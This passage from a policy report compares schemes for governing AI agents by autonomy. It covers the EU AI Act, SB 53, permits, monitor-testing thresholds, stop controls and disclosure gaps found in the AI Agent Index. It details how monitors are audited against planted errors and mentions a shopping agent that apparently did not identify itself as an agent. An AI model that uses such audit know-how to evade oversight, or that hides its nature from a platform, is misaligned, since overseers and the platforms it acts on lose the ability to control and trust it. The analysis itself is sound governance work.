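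Likelihood and severity also need separate limits. A 1% annual chance of losing a day's payments has the same expected cost as ten days of routine errors with the 80% monitor, but only the large loss could ruin a small company. In the memo's example, a 1% chance of serious harm may be acceptable while a 5% chance is not.

The drawback is that an estimate of harm is harder for an inspector to check than whether an agent needs approval. A rule could instead use visible facts that largely determine the harm, such as the largest payment the agent can make without approval and how many payments it can make before something stops it.

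Caputo and colleagues also recommend safety buffers, which keep measurement error from placing a borderline system in too low a tier. For this reason, the monitor above has to catch 170 of the 200 planted errors, rather than 160 (80%). If the pass mark were 160, a monitor with a true detection rate of 78% would still pass about a quarter of the time. Raising the mark to 170 means that even a monitor with a true rate of exactly 80% would pass less than 5% of the time. If the auditor planted 1,000 errors, the pass mark could fall from 85% to about 82%, because a larger test is more precise.

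Under the memo, companies would reassess a system at set points during development, and again after release if its capabilities or the threats around it change. A binding step therefore also needs a trigger for reassessment. For the invoice agent, the trigger could be a new model, a new tool or the discovery of an attack that works on similar agents.

The memo leaves open what form the specified action should take. A regulator could require particular safeguards, or set a limit on risk and let the company find the cheapest way to meet it. The limit leaves more room for better safeguards, but someone has to verify the company's estimate of how much each one reduces risk. Required safeguards are easier to inspect and suit a field where such estimates are still poor. Either way, Caputo and colleagues think governments and the public should decide how much risk is acceptable, since companies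 have a commercial reason to accept more.

### The schemes and permits compared

The table applies the test to the main schemes and permits. The last column shows whether each duty depends on how much an agent does without a person.

| Scheme or permit | Duty-holder | Trigger | Action | Checker | Consequence | Depends on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reavis | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
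| Zheng and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| ARC | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Shajari | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| IMDA | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Autonomy certificate (proposed) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
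| Future of Life Institute (proposed) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes, if enacted | Partly |
| Utah's pilot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| California's driverless permits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Not yet | Slightly |

Reavis says which managers must sign off, and he bases his trigger on what a person approves, which is observable. But most of his safeguards have no standard for passing, the reviewers work for the company, and a company that skips a step faces no penalty.

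ExxonMobil's reviewers can refuse to let a system run at a higher level, which is a real consequence inside the company. They use internal questionnaires to decide what risk is acceptable, and no outsider checks their decisions.

The worked example in ARC doesn't follow ARC's rubric, so two assessors could put the same agent in different tiers. The framework also suggests outside validation for the top tier but doesn't define what an agent must achieve to pass.

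Shajari's software blocks an order when the evidence behind the agent's authority lapses. This binds the agent tightly but not its owner, who writes the policy and can loosen it.

IMDA leaves each organisation to define its own checkpoints. The security agencies' guidance is more exact in places. For example, an inspector could test whether an agent can change its own privileges. Neither document appoints anyone to inspect or punish a company that ignores it.

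Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates that an independent tester would issue and that would lapse when the agent changed, but they do not say which changes are too small to count. A certificate would bind a deployer only if a law, a bank or a customer required it. The Future of Life Institute's proposal would let national authorities reject a system, but deciding whether autonomy is "strong" takes judgment, and nobody can state some of the required proofs exactly.

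Utah's pilot applies to a named company, counts patients and sets the doctor's duties at each stage, but the published stages include no error rate at which the doctor would have to resume approving every prescription. California passes all five parts of the test, because a company needs a separate permit to remove the safety driver and the state has shown that it will withdraw a permission.

SB 53 also passes this test as a reporting rule, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but its duties depend on the size of the model and the kind of incident. The MONITOR Act would add a strong check before release, but it is not law and would apply to advanced models however much autonomy a deployer gave them. The only measures in the table that clearly depend on autonomy and also bind someone cover driving and acne prescriptions.

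### What the early authors said of their own proposals

The two early documents seem to have anticipated these gaps. Shavit and colleagues listed 35 of the many questions they said others would have to settle before anyone could codify their seven practices. They had no strong recommendations on how to structure accountability. Many of the questions correspond to a missing part of the test.

| Question left open in 2023 | Missing part |
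|---|---|
| When does using an agent in an unintended way make the user responsible for the harm? | Duty-holder |
| Do some actions, such as forming a legal contract, always need a person's approval? | Trigger |
| Should people have to spend a minimum time reviewing costly actions? | Action |
| How can anyone evaluate whether human oversight is meaningful? | Checker |
| How should responsibility be divided when nobody can interrupt a harmful agent? | Consequence |

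Later work has partly answered the question about oversight, since a deployer can test approvers by planting bad requests and counting how many they refuse. The division of responsibility is still largely unsettled.

Chan and colleagues likewise did not call for immediate implementation, and they left open how far governments should make their measures compulsory. But one of their examples suggests a workable trigger. An agent that trades in financial markets might face monitoring at least as strict as the law requires for human traders. A regulator could then start from an existing duty instead of defining a new autonomy level.

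### Use, model type and autonomy in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the broadest binding law in this area, and its duties depend mainly on what a system is for and what kind of model it uses. The Act's definition of an AI system includes the phrase "varying levels of autonomy", but a higher level does not move a system into a stricter category. According to the law firm Steptoe's *AI Agents*, the European Commission has confirmed that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions cover them.

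| Duty | What triggers it | Applies from | Role of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited practices | A banned use or effect | February 2025; added bans from 2 December 2026 | None |
| Manage risks of general-purpose models | The model's capabilities | August 2025 | One factor in choosing the models with the strictest duties |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Direct interaction with a person | August 2026 | None |
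| Meet high-risk rules for listed uses | The intended use | 2 December 2027 | Affects the oversight required |
| Meet high-risk rules for regulated products | The system's role in the product | 2 August 2028 | Affects the oversight required |

The dates come from European Parliament Research. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amending law that postponed the high-risk rules entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them would have applied. National authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that a member state can start enforcement only once it has set up its authority.

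Under the EU AI Act, a hiring agent is high-risk whether or not a recruiter approves every rejection. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) quotes the Commission's draft guidelines, under which a provider cannot take a system out of the category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* explains that high-risk systems must have human oversight and remain high-risk when they do. In borderline cases, the kind of human involvement may still help show that a system does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which the Act can exempt.

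This approach closes some of the loopholes in autonomy levels. A deployer gains nothing by employing a clerk who approves everything, or by splitting one hiring agent into several, because Freshfields reports that authorities would assess the connected agents as one system. Only a separable part that does purely procedural work could be left out.

The provider decides for itself whether its system is high-risk, under the supervision of national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call for looking at the provider's instructions, contracts and advertising together. If the software firm sold the invoice agent as an assistant for "all your office work" and the agent could feasibly screen job applicants, the firm might have a high-risk system despite terms of service that forbade that use. The manufacturer would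 take on a provider's duties if it connected an ordinary invoice agent to its hiring records and used it to rank applicants. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Autonomy does affect what the provider of a high-risk system must do, because Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight measures to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The Act gives no scale for this, so a provider must work out how much more oversight a Level 5 hiring agent needs than a Level 4 one. *EU AI Act FAQ*, a summary of the Commission's answers, notes that autonomy and access to tools can also count towards classing a general-purpose model as a systemic risk.

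The invoice agent can therefore move $800,000 a day unsupervised without any high-risk duties, while an agent that only ranks applicants for a careful recruiter will face all of those duties from December 2027. This difference is defensible if the aim is to protect people's rights, but it means the Act can't provide a scale of safeguards that rise with autonomy.

### How voluntary text gains force

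A voluntary scheme can still bind a company through other areas of law. Shavit and colleagues hoped the practices they proposed would inform contracts, insurance and the standard of care that courts expect.

**Contracts.** Contracts can make a private rule binding. Shops, for example, agree to follow the payment card industry's security standard in their contracts with banks. After thieves stole card data from the retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa charged Genesco's banks more than $13 million, and the banks collected the money from Genesco. Genesco sued Visa, disputing that it had broken the standard. The manufacturer's bank could similarly require, in its contract, a tested circuit breaker on any agent that makes payments.

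Online platforms can also set conditions for agents. Amazon complained that Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent, and sued in 2025. Staufer and colleagues cite the case as a challenge to the legitimacy of such agents. Amazon sued under laws against unauthorised computer access, so the case tests whether a platform's refusal can bind an agent whose user has an account there.

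A government can make a voluntary standard a condition of sale, and a supplier that falsely claims to meet it may face a fraud claim. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts. The same fraud law could also apply to a supplier that falsely promised that a person would approve an agent's actions.

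Large buyers can also press developers to loosen safeguards. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

**Audit standards.** Business customers often ask for an auditor's report before they buy software. Staufer and colleagues found that established assurance standards, such as SOC 2 for data controls and ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI, were more common than AI safety frameworks among the agents they studied. Audits against these standards do not necessarily test what an agent does. HubSpot, whose Breeze agents automate business tasks, lists several certifications and a security test by an outside firm, but does not publish the test's methods or results.

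In the EU, a technical standard can have legal effect without being compulsory. A high-risk system that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements that standard covers. European Parliament Research notes that the code of practice for general-purpose models offers no such presumption. Only the quality-management standard has been published so far, so most of the high-risk rules still have no standard that provides this presumption.

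In a negligence case, a court can treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but it can also demand more. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and the court rejected the excuse that few tug companies supplied them. A supplier harmed by an agent could similarly argue that a cheap circuit breaker was a reasonable precaution even if most deployers had none.

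Courts have begun to apply negligence law to AI systems. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discounted fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case involved a chatbot's advice and a small sum, so it is a weak guide to which safeguards a payment agent needs.

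**Consumer protection.** A company that advertises a safeguard can be liable for not providing it. The US Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", for claiming that the service matched a human lawyer without testing whether it did. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the order became final in 2025. A company that promises nothing avoids this liability, so the rule may discourage companies from publishing safety commitments.

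Most of these routes are slow and work only after someone has suffered a loss or noticed a false statement. A bank's contract is probably the most useful for the invoice agent, because the bank can see the payments and stop them without going to court.

### What 30 agents' makers disclose

Without a binding rule, companies differ greatly in what they reveal. For the 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, Staufer and colleagues selected 30 agents from 95 candidates. All 30 were publicly available, useful for many tasks and usable without programming. Each could make at least three tool calls on its own and make changes through a computer. Each also had either many users or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or had a prominent role in AI safety agreements.

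Seven researchers recorded 45 kinds of information about each agent from public sources up to 31 December 2025, but did not test the agents. A second person reviewed every entry. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, but only four made substantive comments. A missing entry therefore means the researchers found no public information, and the company may have a safeguard it has not described.

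Most products cover a range of autonomy levels, so the index gives ranges on Feng and colleagues' scale.

| Type of agent | Number | Usual autonomy levels | Safety information missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 | 60% |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 1 to 2 while people design them; often 3 to 5 in use | 66% |

Developers disclosed less about the safety of the more autonomous types of agent, whereas a tiered scheme would require them to disclose more. Autonomy may not be the cause, since large AI companies make several of the chat applications and publish more about safety generally. The sample also included only five browser agents.

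Across all 30 agents, the researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. They found no results from the company's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a safety report on the agent itself rather than its underlying model.

Stop controls were more common and were documented for 20 agents. Four agents that could run without supervision lacked one: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Breeze can operate at Level 5 when a change in a company's data triggers it. Its access is mostly limited to internal databases and tools, which reduces the harm it can do outside the company but doesn't replace a stop control.

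The index also shows why it is hard to identify who bears the duty. HubSpot cannot foresee every use of Breeze, while its business customers have no way to inspect the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting appears insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed.

### Promises that depend on a threshold

Some AI companies have promised to add safeguards when their models reach a dangerous capability. These promises resemble tiered schemes, but they usually depend on capability rather than autonomy. For half of the agents in the index, the developer referred to a safety framework of this general kind.

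Companies have sometimes kept these commitments. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with biological and similar weapons. Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and added the safeguards its framework required, although it had no definitive proof that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies acted on uncertain evidence, much as a safety buffer would require.

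Companies have also changed the conditions. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly and to keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic narrowed its security standard shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4 to exclude some attacks by insiders. In February 2026 it dropped an earlier promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that a pause would not help while competitors continued.

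These changes were public and may have been made for good reasons, but they show the weakness of a promise when the developer making it also sets the threshold, runs the test and can rewrite the consequence. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. California can therefore penalise a company for breaking its framework, but not simply for choosing a weaker one.

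### The case for leaving steps loose

The best argument for loose steps is that exact ones may soon be wrong. Shavit and colleagues expected that society would have to agree on new practices for each more capable class of system. If the length of tasks that agents can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold between annual reviews. A detailed rule could require an obsolete safeguard and discourage companies from adopting a better one.

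Agents' uses also vary too much for one list of controls. A $4,000 limit per payment makes sense for the invoice agent but is irrelevant to one that schedules hospital appointments. A precise threshold can also be based on a guess. Caputo and colleagues accept that estimates for some risks, such as losing control of an AI system, are too uncertain to support exact tiers, and that harm to people's rights may never be quantifiable.

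These are good reasons to leave some choices to the company, but they don't justify leaving out all five parts of the test. A rule can specify who has the duty and who checks that it is met without choosing a technology. It can also require each deployer to declare a limit and then hold it to that limit. The manufacturer might promise that its agent will lose no more than $10,000 before it stops, while a hospital might promise that its agent will never cancel an urgent appointment. The authority would need enough expertise to reject limits that were too generous, but it would not have to design every safeguard.

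Expiry dates handle fast change better than vague wording does. If task length kept doubling at the same rate, it would less than double between quarterly reviews. Small companies could not afford a full assessment that often, so the quarterly check might cover only the monitor and the stop control, with a full review after a major change.

False precision is a problem when people mistake a threshold for a measurement of risk. Drivers and police can both tell when someone has broken a speed limit, even though going one mile an hour over it doesn't suddenly make driving dangerous. A numerical limit on an agent can work the same way if it includes a margin for error and the auditor changes the test often enough that a deployer cannot simply prepare for it.

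Where nobody can estimate a probability, Caputo and colleagues suggest basing tiers on scenarios. Early signs of a harmful scenario would place a system in a lower tier than the full harm would. For example, if the invoice agent tried to use a bank account without permission, the manufacturer might have to go back to approving every payment until an outside investigator had found the cause.
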